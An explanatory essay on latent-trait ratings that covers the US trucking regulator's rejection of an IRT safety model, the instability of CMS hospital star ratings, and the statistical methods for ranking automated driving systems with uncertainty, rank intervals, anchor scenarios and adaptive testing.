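A rating that fits the data well can still fail if the organisations it rates can't understand or reproduce it. Two US agencies have faced this problem with latent-trait models. The regulator of truck and bus companies built such a model and rejected it in 2023. The agency that rates hospitals used one for almost five years before replacing it with simple averages in 2021.

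### The existing score for truck and bus companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates hundreds of thousands of companies and can investigate only a small share of them. Crash records alone are a poor guide to which companies to investigate, because most companies are small and crashes are rare. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a review ordered by Congress, calculates that a truck driven 150,000 miles a year would average 470 years between fatal crashes and 23 years between crashes with injuries. At twice the usual risk, the average gap between fatal crashes would still be 235 years.

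FMCSA therefore relies mainly on violations that inspectors find at the roadside, such as defective brakes or speeding. Its Safety Measurement System (SMS), in use since 2010, sorts violations into six categories and treats past crashes as a seventh. In each category, SMS adds up a company's violations over two years, giving more weight to recent and severe ones. It then divides the total by the number of inspections or, for unsafe driving, by fleet size adjusted for mileage.

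FMCSA compares each company with others that have a similar number of inspections or other safety events and gives it a percentile, where 100 is the worst. According to FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023), most freight companies may receive a warning letter or other intervention once they reach the 65th percentile in the three categories most closely related to crashes, or the 80th in the others. Companies with too little data get no percentile.

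The comparison groups can make a company rank worse after a clean inspection. In an example from FMCSA, a company with ten inspections is at the 53rd percentile. It then passes an eleventh without a violation, which improves its underlying score but moves it into a group with more inspections, where it ranks at the 75th percentile. In the category for drivers' working hours, one group ends at ten inspections and the threshold for intervention is the 65th percentile for most freight companies, so a clean inspection could push a company over the threshold.

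The National Academies found SMS reasonable overall. They objected that its severity weights relied on expert opinion and dated evidence, and that it did not show how uncertain a company's rank was. They recommended that FMCSA develop an IRT model over two years and replace SMS with that model if it performed well.

### The model that the National Academies proposed

An inspection plays the part of a trial here, and a violation is a failure. There are six types of inspection, and the type determines which of 899 possible violations an inspector can record. The model's first part predicts how often inspectors stop each company. The number of inspections of type j at company i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with mean

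Eᵢ × λᵢⱼ

where Eᵢ is the company's exposure, such as miles driven, and λᵢⱼ is its inspection rate per unit of exposure. The rate can depend on characteristics that are not themselves signs of safety, such as where the company's trucks travel and what they carry.

The other part predicts what inspectors find. If they check company i for violation k in n inspections, the number of times they find it follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability pᵢₖ, where

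log(pᵢₖ/(1 − pᵢₖ)) = βₖ − αₖθᵢ

Here θᵢ is the company's latent safety score, βₖ sets how common the violation is at a company of average safety, and αₖ is the discrimination, which replaces the expert's severity weight. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is the two-parameter model in slightly different notation, with failures in place of passes.

The minus sign makes a high θ mean a safe company, as the panel said when it introduced the model. But a high θ means an unsafe company in the volume's worked example of a ranking and in a trial fit in its appendix, which uses a plus sign. The two conventions give the same ranking once θ is reversed, but an agency that mixed them up would send its warning letters to the safest companies.

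The appendix *Item Response Theory Example Using Motor Carrier Management Information System Data* (Spertus, 2017) gives estimates of −3.6 for β and 0.76 for α for the violation of speeding by 6 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. With these values, inspectors would find this violation in 2.7% of inspections at an average company, 1.3% at a company one standard deviation safer, and 5.5% at a company one standard deviation less safe.

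In the basic model, exposure affects only the predicted number of inspections. The safety score depends on violations per inspection, so a company's mileage doesn't change it. The panel also described an extension that links the two parts, so that a high inspection rate can be evidence about safety. This could matter a lot for unsafe driving, because speeding is often the reason for an inspection.

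### Thinly inspected companies

A company with two inspections might look terrible or perfect by luck, so SMS ranks only companies with a minimum amount of data. The IRT model would instead score every company with at least one inspection and give a range of plausible values for each score.

The National Academies proposed ranking companies by the probability that they truly belong among the worst, rather than by their scores. In their example, an agency wants to find the worst two of five companies. One company has the second-worst estimated score, but the estimate is so imprecise that the company has only a 60% probability of being in the bottom two. Another company's score is slightly better but much more precise, which gives it a 96% probability, so the agency would act on that company.

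The panel noted that small companies have such uncertain scores that they would rarely reach a high probability, so the agency would find it very difficult to classify any of them as unsafe. The remedy was to compare small companies only with each other, but a company's rating could then jump suddenly when it grew into the next size group.

Spertus's trial avoided the problem by including only 865 companies, each with at least 100 vehicles, and 35 types of unsafe-driving violation. For these companies, the latent score was almost interchangeable with the number of violations per inspection, as the experiments with AI models and complete tables would suggest. The appendix describes the trial as a toy model that shows only that the method can run on the agency's data, but the result was an early sign that IRT might add little for companies with many inspections.

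### The rejection in 2023

FMCSA's *The National Academy of Sciences Correlation Study*, a plan from June 2018, scheduled a full-scale run of the IRT model for April 2019. In February 2023, the agency announced that it would not adopt IRT. Two of its five reasons concerned the companies the model picked out, two concerned transparency, and one concerned running time.

FMCSA found the model heavily biased towards flagging small companies with few inspections and little time on the road. The panel had feared the opposite bias, but either can occur, depending on how the agency ranks companies. Suppose an average company has a violation in 20% of inspections, and discrimination is 1. A small company has violations in two of three inspections, and a large one in 120 of 400. The model's most probable scores put the small company 0.87 standard deviations on the unsafe side of average and the large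 one 0.53, so an agency that ranks by score acts on the small company first. But the large company is more likely to be among the worst 35%, with a probability of about 91%, compared with 73% for the small one. An agency that ranks by this probability therefore acts on the large company first.

When FMCSA applied SMS's comparison groups and minimum data requirements to the IRT model, the two methods gave similar results. The bias therefore came mostly from the rules for which carriers to rank and which to compare them with, and an agency can use those rules with either method. This also weakens the case for IRT, because a complicated model that produces nearly the same list as a weighted average needs some other advantage to be worth using.

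The objection about exposure was that the model ignored fleet size and mileage in the unsafe-driving category. Suppose two companies each have ten speeding violations in 20 inspections, but one drove one million miles and the other ten million. Their violation rates per inspection are equal, but the first company has ten times as many violations per mile. FMCSA reported that the companies IRT identified for unsafe driving had much lower crash rates than those SMS identified. Ignoring exposure is a serious fault in a safety rating, but other latent-trait models can avoid it. Spertus had already pointed out that miles might be a better basis than inspections for these violations, and that the model would then need a Poisson distribution. In that version, the expected number of violations is Eᵢ × exp(βₖ − αₖθᵢ), where Eᵢ is the company's mileage, and the company with ten million miles would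 get the better score.

Running time was the most practical objection. The IRT model took four weeks to run, compared with two days for SMS, and FMCSA updates its scores every month. The National Academies had warned that a Bayesian model with 20 to 30 million observations would need specialists and probably new software. A four-week run makes even small changes hard to test, but it was that long because of the size of the data and the fitting method. The agency could have estimated the violation parameters once a year and updated only the companies' scores each month.

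### Explaining a score and reproducing it

The other two objections are harder to resolve. FMCSA argued that most companies and members of the public could not readily understand an IRT model, whereas they could reproduce SMS results with simple mathematics. It also argued that a company could not calculate its own IRT result or tell which violations had hurt it most, because the model can only produce results for all companies together.

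Latent-trait ratings are inherently hard to explain because nobody can observe θ, and its value depends on a formula that most company owners have never seen. The National Academies had nevertheless listed transparency as an advantage of IRT, meaning that a statistician can see every assumption of the model written down and test whether a violation is related to the others. Neither is possible with a severity weight of 7 assigned by an expert. To company owners, transparency meant knowing why their score went up last month.

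SMS was less transparent than FMCSA's comparison suggests. The National Academies had described both SMS and their own proposal as complicated, and noted that companies could not easily track their standing under SMS either. A company can calculate its own violation total but not its percentile, which depends on every other company in the group.

An agency could also make an IRT score calculable by fixing the violation parameters in advance. With a bell-shaped prior on the scores, a company's most probable score is then the value of θ that satisfies

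θ = Σ αₖ × (nₖpₖ − yₖ)

where nₖ is the number of inspections that checked for violation k, yₖ is the number that found it, and nₖpₖ is the number expected at that θ. The terms of the sum show which violations lowered the score most. A small web page could solve the equation from the company's own records. This would meet the objection that companies can't calculate their results, but not the objection that few of them would understand the calculation.

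FMCSA adopted a similar idea for its revised SMS. It will calculate benchmark values for the comparison groups periodically and hold them fixed in between, so a change in a company's percentile will depend only on its own record. This removes most of the difference between the two methods on this point.

### Critics and supporters of the decision

Transport Topics' *Transportation Experts Divided on FMCSA's Rejection of IRT* collected reactions from the industry and the panel. Three panel members, Joel Greenhouse, Sharon-Lise Normand and Michael Cohen, welcomed the changes to SMS but regretted that FMCSA had developed the model in-house, without specialists who knew its computational difficulties. But FMCSA said it had hired experts in large-scale IRT modelling and paid for a standing committee of the National Academies to advise it. Brenda Lantz, also on the panel, accepted that the model's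 running time and the difficulty of explaining it were real obstacles.

Steve Bryan, who had built an IRT model of trucking companies at the data firm SambaSafety, thought FMCSA had given in to complaints. He argued that people trust IQ and credit scores without being told how they are computed. The comparison is only partly convincing. Lenders can check credit scores against loan defaults, but nobody can observe whether a company's θ is right, and a company facing an investigation has good reason to ask how the agency chose it.

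Five of the seven public comments on the IRT decision supported it, according to a later FMCSA notice, *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024). The American Trucking Associations wanted a method that it could easily explain to drivers. The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed with the decision and proposed running IRT in parallel with SMS as an additional check. That would have taken more computing time, but it would have shown which companies the two methods ranked differently. Publishing both kinds of ranking for driving systems would be useful for the same reason.

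In *About item response theory models and how they work*, Sedransk had answered "it depends" to the question of whether IRT would do better. The data were complex and the industry varied, so success would depend on the particular model. The record supports this view. FMCSA showed that one version of IRT did not suit its purpose, but did not rule out others.

### What the regulator kept

The work on IRT changed SMS even though FMCSA dropped the model. FMCSA used factor analysis to look for violations that tend to occur at the same companies. Drug and alcohol violations were strongly associated with unsafe driving, so FMCSA merged the two categories. The same analysis supported dividing vehicle maintenance into defects that a driver could notice and all others.

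FMCSA also combined the 959 violations in SMS, and 14 previously unused ones, into 116 groups. Inspectors could record the same faulty brake under one or more of several codes, and a company looked worse if the inspector used more of them. In a latent-trait model, such codes would violate local independence. A driving test has the same problem if a single crash produces failures for "collision", "minimum distance" and "late braking".

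FMCSA tested regression and IRT models as ways to improve its old severity weights, which ran from 1 to 10, then chose much simpler weights of 1 and 2. The higher weight applies to violations serious enough to take a driver or vehicle off the road, and to some driving offences that disqualify a driver. FMCSA concluded that recording whether a violation occurred mattered more than giving each one a customised weight. This is evidence against the main benefit the panel had expected from IRT. The evidence is limited because FMCSA judged the weights by the crash rates of the companies flagged under them, and most of those companies probably have so many violations that they would be flagged under any sensible weights.

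Some complaints remained after the revision. Inspection practices differ between states, and the American Trucking Associations object that scores often reflect where a company operates instead of how safely it operates. The panel had expected IRT to correct for such differences. FMCSA tested a geographic adjustment while designing the IRT model but concluded that it would not help identify high-risk companies.

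In November 2024 FMCSA confirmed the changes but left the launch date to a later notice. As of June 2026, nine years after the panel's report, it was still using the old version rather than the IRT model or its simpler replacement. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes the same seven categories, including the separate one for drugs and alcohol. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* quotes Sue Lawless, formerly the agency's chief safety officer, urging it to introduce the new version in 2026.

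### Checking the ratings against crashes

There are enough later crashes in trucking to test a rating, which is not true of most comparisons of automated systems. FMCSA compares the crash rates of companies that SMS flags with those of other companies, and in the 2023 notice the flagged group's rate was 61% higher.

An agency can usually raise the crash rate among flagged companies by flagging fewer of them, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that a method is better. FMCSA's figures for two of the reorganised categories illustrate why the number flagged also matters.

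| Category | Companies flagged | Their crashes | Crashes per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving, old | 12,786 | 27,255 | 10.32 |
| Unsafe driving, with drugs and alcohol | 13,353 | 27,550 | 10.63 |
| Vehicle maintenance, old | 18,764 | 23,675 | 8.06 |
| Vehicle maintenance, either new category | 22,092 | 31,666 | 7.47 |

The new unsafe-driving category flags more companies, and those companies have a higher crash rate, so it is better on both measures. The maintenance categories also flag more companies, with more crashes in total but a lower crash rate. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many companies the agency can deal with. FMCSA reported that the revised system as a whole flagged 3% more companies than the old one, and that their crash rate was 10% higher, which is fairly good evidence that the simplifications did no harm.

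FMCSA measures crashes per vehicle, so companies whose trucks drive more miles look riskier on this test than they would if it counted crashes per mile. The National Academies also considered such group averages an incomplete validation. In their view, a full validation would check that the model fits, that frequent violators operate unsafely, and that companies that operate unsafely have more crashes. The second check requires inspecting maintenance, scheduling and loading at a sample of companies, which FMCSA had not done because of the cost.

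A company's rating is only weakly related to its own crash rate, even if the group at the bottom of the ranking is clearly more dangerous than the group at the top. In Spertus's trial, the rank correlation between the latent score and crashes per mile was 0.23. The correlation is low partly because even large companies have few crashes, so their crash rates vary by chance.

### Hospital star ratings

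When the trucking panel published its recommendation, Carnegie Mellon University, the employer of panel co-chair Joel Greenhouse, cited hospital rankings as a successful use of IRT. The best-known US hospital rating soon had problems with a closely related model. Since 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older people, has given hospitals one to five stars. It originally sorted its quality measures into seven groups, including mortality, readmissions and safety of care. A latent-variable model produced a score for each group, and CMS combined the scores using fixed weights, including 22% for safety of care.

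The safety group contained eight measures. Six were rates of infections caught in hospital, one was the rate of complications after hip and knee replacements, and one, called PSI-90, combined several other complications such as pressure ulcers and falls. For each measure, the model assumed

hospital's result = γ × latent quality + error

after putting all the results on a common scale. The loading, γ, plays the same part as discrimination in the 2PL, and the data determine it. If every measure has a variance of 1, the model weights each in proportion to γ/(1 − γ²), which rises steeply as γ approaches 1. With one loading of 0.9 and seven of 0.3, a single measure gets 67% of the weight and each of the others less than 5%.

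PSI-90 dominated the safety score in the December 2017 release, but the hip and knee measure dominated in the ratings that CMS prepared for July 2018. Suppose a hospital is one standard deviation better than average on PSI-90, one standard deviation worse on hip and knee complications, and average on the rest. With the loadings above, its weighted safety score would fall from 0.63 to −0.63 if the two measures swapped loadings, even with no change in its results. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would drop from five stars to three and publicly challenged the calculation. CMS postponed the release until February 2019.

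The weights were unstable because the safety measures correlated only weakly. A hospital that prevents urinary infections isn't necessarily good at replacing hips. When measures share little variation, a one-trait model can fit the data almost equally well by tying the trait to one measure or to another, and a small change in the data can decide which. The agency estimated the loadings from thousands of hospitals, so a small sample alone doesn't explain the instability.

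In 2020 CMS decided to replace the latent-variable model with a simple average of the standardised measures in each group, starting with the 2021 ratings. This let hospitals see in advance how much each measure would count. The technical expert panel that advised on the redesign supported the change.

The new method involves more than averaging. CMS first subtracts the national average from a hospital's score on each measure and divides by the standard deviation. Unlike a plain average of raw rates, this corrects for some measures being harder than others, much as additive adjustment does. CMS also uses hierarchical models to adjust hospitals' outcomes for how ill their patients were on admission, as the National Academies describe. This means a hospital can't easily check its mortality results, even though it can check how CMS averages them.

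Averaging did not make the stars fully stable either. CMS still sets the cutoffs between stars by clustering hospitals with similar scores, so a hospital can gain or lose a star because other hospitals' scores changed. CMS also compares each hospital only with those that have results in the same number of measure groups. A hospital that gains enough results for another group is then compared with a different set of hospitals, much like the trucking company with the eleventh inspection.

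Equal weights still let a hospital with poor safety results get five stars if it did well elsewhere. In late 2025 CMS adopted a rule that limits hospitals in the worst quarter for safety of care to four stars in the 2026 ratings. From 2027 such hospitals will instead lose one star, to a minimum of one. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures. They work like a minimum standard in one category. CMS could explain them in a sentence, and they require no estimation.

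### How far the lessons apply to automated systems

Some of FMCSA's difficulties disappear when the tester designs the test. Inspectors often stop a truck because it is speeding, so the number of inspections depends partly on the behaviour being measured. A tester avoids this problem by giving every system 20 runs in each scenario. Testers can also run anchor scenarios and fill empty cells, while FMCSA has to use whatever inspections took place. A computer can fit a model of a dozen systems in seconds, so running time hardly matters either.

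Unstable weights are a greater risk when few systems are compared. CMS's loadings changed order even with data from thousands of hospitals, and the discriminations in a comparison of ten driving systems would be estimated from far less data. A developer whose system fell from first to fourth because re-estimation changed the weight of a roundabout scenario would justifiably object, as Rush did. The Rasch model avoids this problem, and a tester who also fixes the difficulties should announce when they will next be revised.

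The case for a latent trait may also be weaker for automated driving systems. The National Academies justified using one for trucking companies by arguing that a company's safety culture causes many different violations, from worn brakes to tired drivers. A driving system has separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path, and a weakness in one need not affect scenarios that depend on another. The checks for a single scale are therefore especially important before anyone applies the trucking panel's model to automated driving systems.

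FMCSA has to explain its ratings to owners of a single truck. Developers of automated vehicles employ statisticians who can rerun a published model on a published table, so a latent-trait rating is easier to explain to them. But a testing body also needs the trust of passengers, journalists and courts, who can't rerun the model. It could publish the pass rates in each scenario beside the latent scores, and name the scenarios that make the latent ranking differ from the ranking by average pass rate. If it can't explain those differences in plain words, the average is easier to defend.

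Checking scores against crash rates will be much harder for driving systems than for companies. With 865 companies, a correlation of 0.23 between score and crash rate has a 95% range of roughly 0.17 to 0.29. With ten driving systems, the same correlation would have a range of −0.47 to 0.75, so the evaluator could not tell whether higher-ranked systems crashed more or less often. Systems still in testing may have no crash record, and a system with a long record has often had several software changes during that time.

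## Reporting uncertainty and choosing the next tests

Every ranking method ranks all the systems, even when a few more trials could reverse the order. Before publishing a ranking, the evaluator has to calculate how far each system's rank could have shifted by chance. The same calculation helps the evaluator choose further tests.

### How uncertain a gap is

The example of X, Y and Z is small enough to work by hand. X ran only the hard scenario (H), Y ran only the easy one (E), Z ran both, and the Rasch model put X 1.99 units ahead of Y. That lead combines four observed log-odds:

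(X in H − Z in H) + (Z in E − Y in E)

With n trials and a pass rate of p, an observed log-odds has a variance of about 1/(n × p × (1 − p)). The cells are independent, so all four variances add up, even for the terms that are subtracted.

| Cell | Pass rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| X in H | 73% | 5.07/n |
| Z in H | 50% | 4.00/n |
| Z in E | 88% | 9.47/n |
| Y in E | 73% | 5.07/n |
| Lead of X over Y | | 23.6/n |

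With 100 trials per cell, the variance of the lead is 0.236, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.49. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so X leads by 1.99 ± 0.95 and is almost certainly ahead. With 20 trials per cell and the same pass rates, the lead is 1.99 ± 2.13. This range, −0.14 to 4.12, includes zero, so the results do not establish which system is ahead.

Z's two cells account for 57% of the variance. If X and Y had instead each run H 20 times, and Y had passed 27% as the model predicts, the lead would still be 1.99, but the margin would be only 1.40. Those 40 direct trials would have been enough to establish which system is ahead, whereas the 80 trials linked through Z were not, because an indirect comparison also includes chance error in the linking system's results. These margins cover only chance error, not the possibility that Z is particularly weak in one of the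 scenarios.

Some published formulas leave out part of the uncertainty. Spagliardi and colleagues calculate a score's standard error as if the scenarios' difficulties and discriminations were known exactly, which is reasonable after calibration on many systems. In the example with 20 trials per cell, their formula would leave out Z's errors and give a margin of about 1.40 instead of 2.13. Kang derives standard errors from the likelihood of all the parameters together, so they include the uncertainty in the difficulties.

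### From gaps to rank intervals

A rank interval gives the range of places a system could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build it by testing each pair of systems. A system's best plausible place is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse. They use a stricter threshold than for a single comparison, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false result.

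In the first results table, the Rasch model ranked the systems C, A, B, D. Of the six gaps between pairs of systems, only C's lead over D, 1.34 ± 1.04, is larger than its uncertainty. C's lead over A, for example, is 0.19 ± 1.58. C could therefore rank anywhere from first to third, D anywhere from second to fourth, and A and B anywhere.

The bootstrap is a more common method. The evaluator draws a new data set with replacement from the observed results, ranks the systems again, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of a system's ranks form its interval. A Bayesian analysis can instead rank the systems once for each posterior draw of their safety scores, as the National Academies suggested for trucking companies.

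The ordinary bootstrap gives unreliable rank intervals when systems are equally good. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, its intervals contained the full range of ranks shared by tied systems only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. This happens because chance separates tied systems in the observed results, and the bootstrap resamples from those results. The bootstrap also shows no uncertainty for a perfect record, since resampling from 20 passes in 20 trials always gives 20 passes. Posterior draws allow for unseen failures, but how many depends on the prior.

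### What to resample

If the ranking is only about the listed scenarios, the evaluator should resample trials within each cell. If the list stands for a wider range of situations, the evaluator should resample whole scenarios, keeping every system's results for each one, so that all systems still face the same list. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the test's questions but not on the wider population.

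Redrawing scenarios normally also captures the chance variation between trials, because the observed pass rates contain it, but not when the list of scenarios is short. In an earlier table, System K led System L by exactly eight points in each of the three scenarios they shared. Any redrawing of those scenarios gives a lead of eight points, so the lead looks certain. Redrawing the 50 trials in each cell gives a margin of error of about ten points. Redrawing both scenarios and trials is safer for short lists, although it makes intervals somewhat too wide when the list is long.

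When the table has gaps, a random draw of scenarios can also leave a system with no results. In half of all random draws of two scenarios from the X, Y and Z table, the same scenario comes up twice, and X or Y then has no results.

Comparing the two sources of variation also helps in deciding whether to run more trials or add more scenarios. NIST describes two sets of questions on which AI models averaged about 83%. On the questions about data tables, models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on the same question, and the questions differed less. To estimate performance on similar questions, adding new questions would help more for the data tables, while repeating trials would be relatively more useful for the logical fallacies.

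Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate the range of ranks a system might take on a single new task. More testing does not necessarily narrow this range. Systems M and N swap ranks between day and night, so each could come first or second in a new scenario, however many trials they have run.

### Tiers and the winner's score

When rank intervals overlap heavily, tiers describe the results better than individual ranks, which suggest more precision than the results have. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 AI models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They used bootstrap draws of 268 tasks instead of 500, which makes the bootstrap more reliable when models are nearly tied. The two leading models, tied at 79.2%, came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third model came first in 26.4%. The top tier contained 13 models.

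Xu and colleagues form tiers by going down the ranking and adding systems to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one place. With the intervals above, that rule would put Systems A to D in one tier, although C is clearly better than D. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, instead place a system at least one tier below any system that the data show to be better. Their rule puts A, B and C in the first tier and D in the second, which suits a safety ranking better.

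A report should warn that the winner's score is probably too high, because systems usually finish first partly by luck. Suppose ten systems each have a true pass rate of 90% and run 100 trials. The best observed rate will average about 94%, so the winner will seem to fail about 6% of the time instead of 10%. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the top score, which is about the size of a typical improvement. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. A testing body can avoid the bias by retesting the winner and publishing only the pass rate from the new runs.

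### Systems that have not failed

The variance formula breaks down when a system has passed every trial. The evaluator can instead find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, and restricted it to more than 30 cases.

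The limit applies only to the mix of scenarios in the runs. If the 300 runs were 30 in each of ten scenarios, the failure rate in any one scenario could still be about 10%.

Zero failures is also weak evidence that a system is safer than one with only a few. Suppose one system has no failures in 300 runs and another has two. If the systems were equally safe, both failures would fall on the same one half the time. When one system has no failures, the other must have at least six for the probability of so uneven a split by chance to fall below 5%. For systems this good, the evaluator should report a tie and publish the limits.

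### What to publish

Evaluators should report the ranking with the target they chose before testing, including any weights, and the full results table. The table should list the number of passes and trials for each tested cell and the reason for each empty one. Readers can then recalculate the ranking or apply their own weights.

The report should include both rankings, their intervals, and the cause of each difference between them. In the table of Systems A to D, for example, A ranks first by average pass rate but second under the latent-trait model because it never ran the two hardest scenarios.

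The evaluator should also repeat the analysis leaving out one scenario or one system at a time, and tell readers when a single scenario decides which system ranks first. If we drop the daytime pedestrian scenario, the only one that A and C share, A's latent score rises from 0.24 to 0.84 and C's falls from 0.43 to 0.34, so A replaces C in first place. If we instead drop System B, C's lead over A grows from 0.19 to 0.54, although neither has a new result.

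A rank is relative, so it doesn't show whether any system is safe enough. The National Academies noted that if an agency always acts on the worst 20% of companies, it will act on safer and safer ones as the industry improves. They suggested relating the scores to crashes in the following year, which would allow a fixed limit on the predicted crash rate. If there is no crash record, the failure limits in the most dangerous scenarios are the closest substitute.

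### Anchor scenarios

Anchor scenarios, which every system runs, put the results of separate test campaigns on one scale.

Suppose two campaigns share four anchors, and a separate Rasch model is fitted to each campaign, so the two scales have different zeros. Three of the anchors come out 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 units harder on the second scale than on the first, and the fourth comes out 1.9 units harder. Averaging the first three gives a correction of 0.6, which would be subtracted from every score and difficulty in the second campaign. Something about the fourth scenario probably changed, such as the street lighting. Including it would raise the correction to 0.93 and lower every system's score in the second campaign by another 0.3 units. The change would have been undetectable if the campaigns had shared only one anchor.

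Anchors should cover a wide range of difficulty. A scenario that a system passes 99% of the time needs about 25 times as many trials as one it passes half the time to estimate the log-odds of passing equally precisely. An anchor that suits a weak system is therefore little use for measuring a strong one. Spagliardi and colleagues describe a way to choose a small fixed set of test items, and the same method could be used to choose anchors. They sort the items by difficulty into four equal groups, then take from each group in turn the item that most reduces the standard errors of the models' scores.

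Spreading the choice of items over the four groups gave mixed results. With about 3,000 items from SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice test, it raised the rank correlation with the full test from 0.82 to 0.91, but with only six items from AIR-Bench 2024, it lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.84. Spreading anchors over the groups is still worthwhile, because nobody knows in advance how good the systems in the next campaign will be.

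The anchors should also include each major type of scenario, since a difference between two night tests cannot be detected with daytime anchors. Developers may tune their systems to scenarios they know will recur. Balkır and colleagues raise this concern about test items that a selection method predictably favours, and recommend recalibrating from time to time. A testing body can keep the exact parameters of its anchors secret and replace a few anchors in each campaign, as long as enough old ones remain to link the results.

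### Which test to run next

Running trials in an empty cell often reduces uncertainty more than adding trials to a cell that already has some. In the X, Y and Z example with 20 trials per cell, the margin on X's lead was 2.13. Twenty more trials of Z in E, the noisiest cell, would reduce it to 1.90. Twenty trials of Y in H, which Y has never run, would reduce it to about 1.32 because they would allow a direct comparison of Y with X.

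If the scenarios' parameters are already known, the evaluator can calculate how much one trial would reveal about a system's score. This quantity is the Fisher information:

a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the scenario's discrimination and P is the system's chance of passing. The information from separate trials adds up, and the standard error of the score is one divided by the square root of the total. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a scenario's information peaks at a²/4, when the system's score equals the scenario's difficulty. A trial that the system is almost certain to pass adds very little information.

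Suppose a system's current score is 1 and testers can run one of two scenarios.

| Scenario | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of passing | Information per trial | Trials for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout merge | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| Tyre on the road at night | 2 | 2 | 12% | 0.42 | 27 |

The tyre scenario is the better choice, even though the system will probably fail it, because its high discrimination outweighs the poor match between its difficulty and the system's score. For a system with a score of 0, the merge would be better, with information of 0.20 against 0.07 for the tyre scenario.

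This choice depends on discrimination estimates that may be poor. Picking the scenarios with the highest estimates favours those whose estimates chance has inflated, just as a ranking favours lucky systems. Under the Rasch model, where every scenario has the same discrimination, the rule is to run the scenario whose outcome is most uncertain.

### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing chooses the next scenario after every result. Testers first estimate the scenarios' parameters from the results of systems that have already run them. A new system starts with a provisional score, usually 0. Testers run the scenario with the highest information at that score, update the score, and choose again from the remaining scenarios. They stop when they reach a set number of runs or a small enough standard error.

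The table follows a new system through three runs. It assumes a Rasch model, scenarios with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a prior on the score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Run | Difficulty of the scenario | Result | New score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | Pass | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | Fail | 0.70 | 0.78 |

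After the first pass, the scenario of difficulty 1 is closest to the new score, so the testers run it next. The score is still very uncertain after three runs, but the testers have not used any runs on the easy scenarios, which the system would probably have passed.

In a ranking of several systems, testers also have to choose which system to test. Balkır and colleagues test only models whose order is still in doubt, and prefer those that are uncertain and cheap to run. They calculate the probability that one model is better than another as

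Φ(gap ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. With standard errors of 0.3, a gap of 0.9 gives 98% and a gap of 0.7 gives 95%. They stop testing a neighbouring pair once the probability passes 97.5% and report a tie if the budget runs out first.

The stopping rule used 32% fewer items than testing every model on as many items as the most heavily tested model, but it ranked the models slightly less accurately. The method was right about 99% of the pairs it put in a definite order, but it declared 51% of pairs tied, compared with 26% when it used the full data.

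Stopping as soon as the order looks clear makes errors more likely, because every look at the results is another chance to be misled. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations. Their own method stays valid however often testers check the results, but only if they don't choose test items adaptively. A simple safeguard for adaptive tests is to confirm any close decision with new runs, using a number of runs set in advance.

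### Savings and exceptions

Spagliardi and colleagues also tried adaptive selection on their six sets of AI safety tests. They again compared the order of ten held-out models with their order on the full test, measuring agreement by rank correlation.

| Test set | Items in the full test | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 agreement | Agreement with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
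| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with about 3,000 | 0.97 |

Wherever adaptive selection reached an agreement of 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer items than the full test, and 99.9% fewer on AIR-Bench. On HarmBench, however, random selection did just as well, so the saving there did not come from adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did better than random selection only at the very start, with an agreement of about 0.71 against 0.46 after 19 items. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with about 3,000. Adaptive selection may have fallen behind because only 19 models were available to calibrate more than 11,000 items, so many items that seemed informative may have had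 high discrimination estimates by chance.

An agreement of 0.90 is also a modest standard. If the first and second of ten systems swapped places, the third and fourth did the same, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. A ranking at 0.90 can separate good systems from bad ones but may well put the wrong system first.

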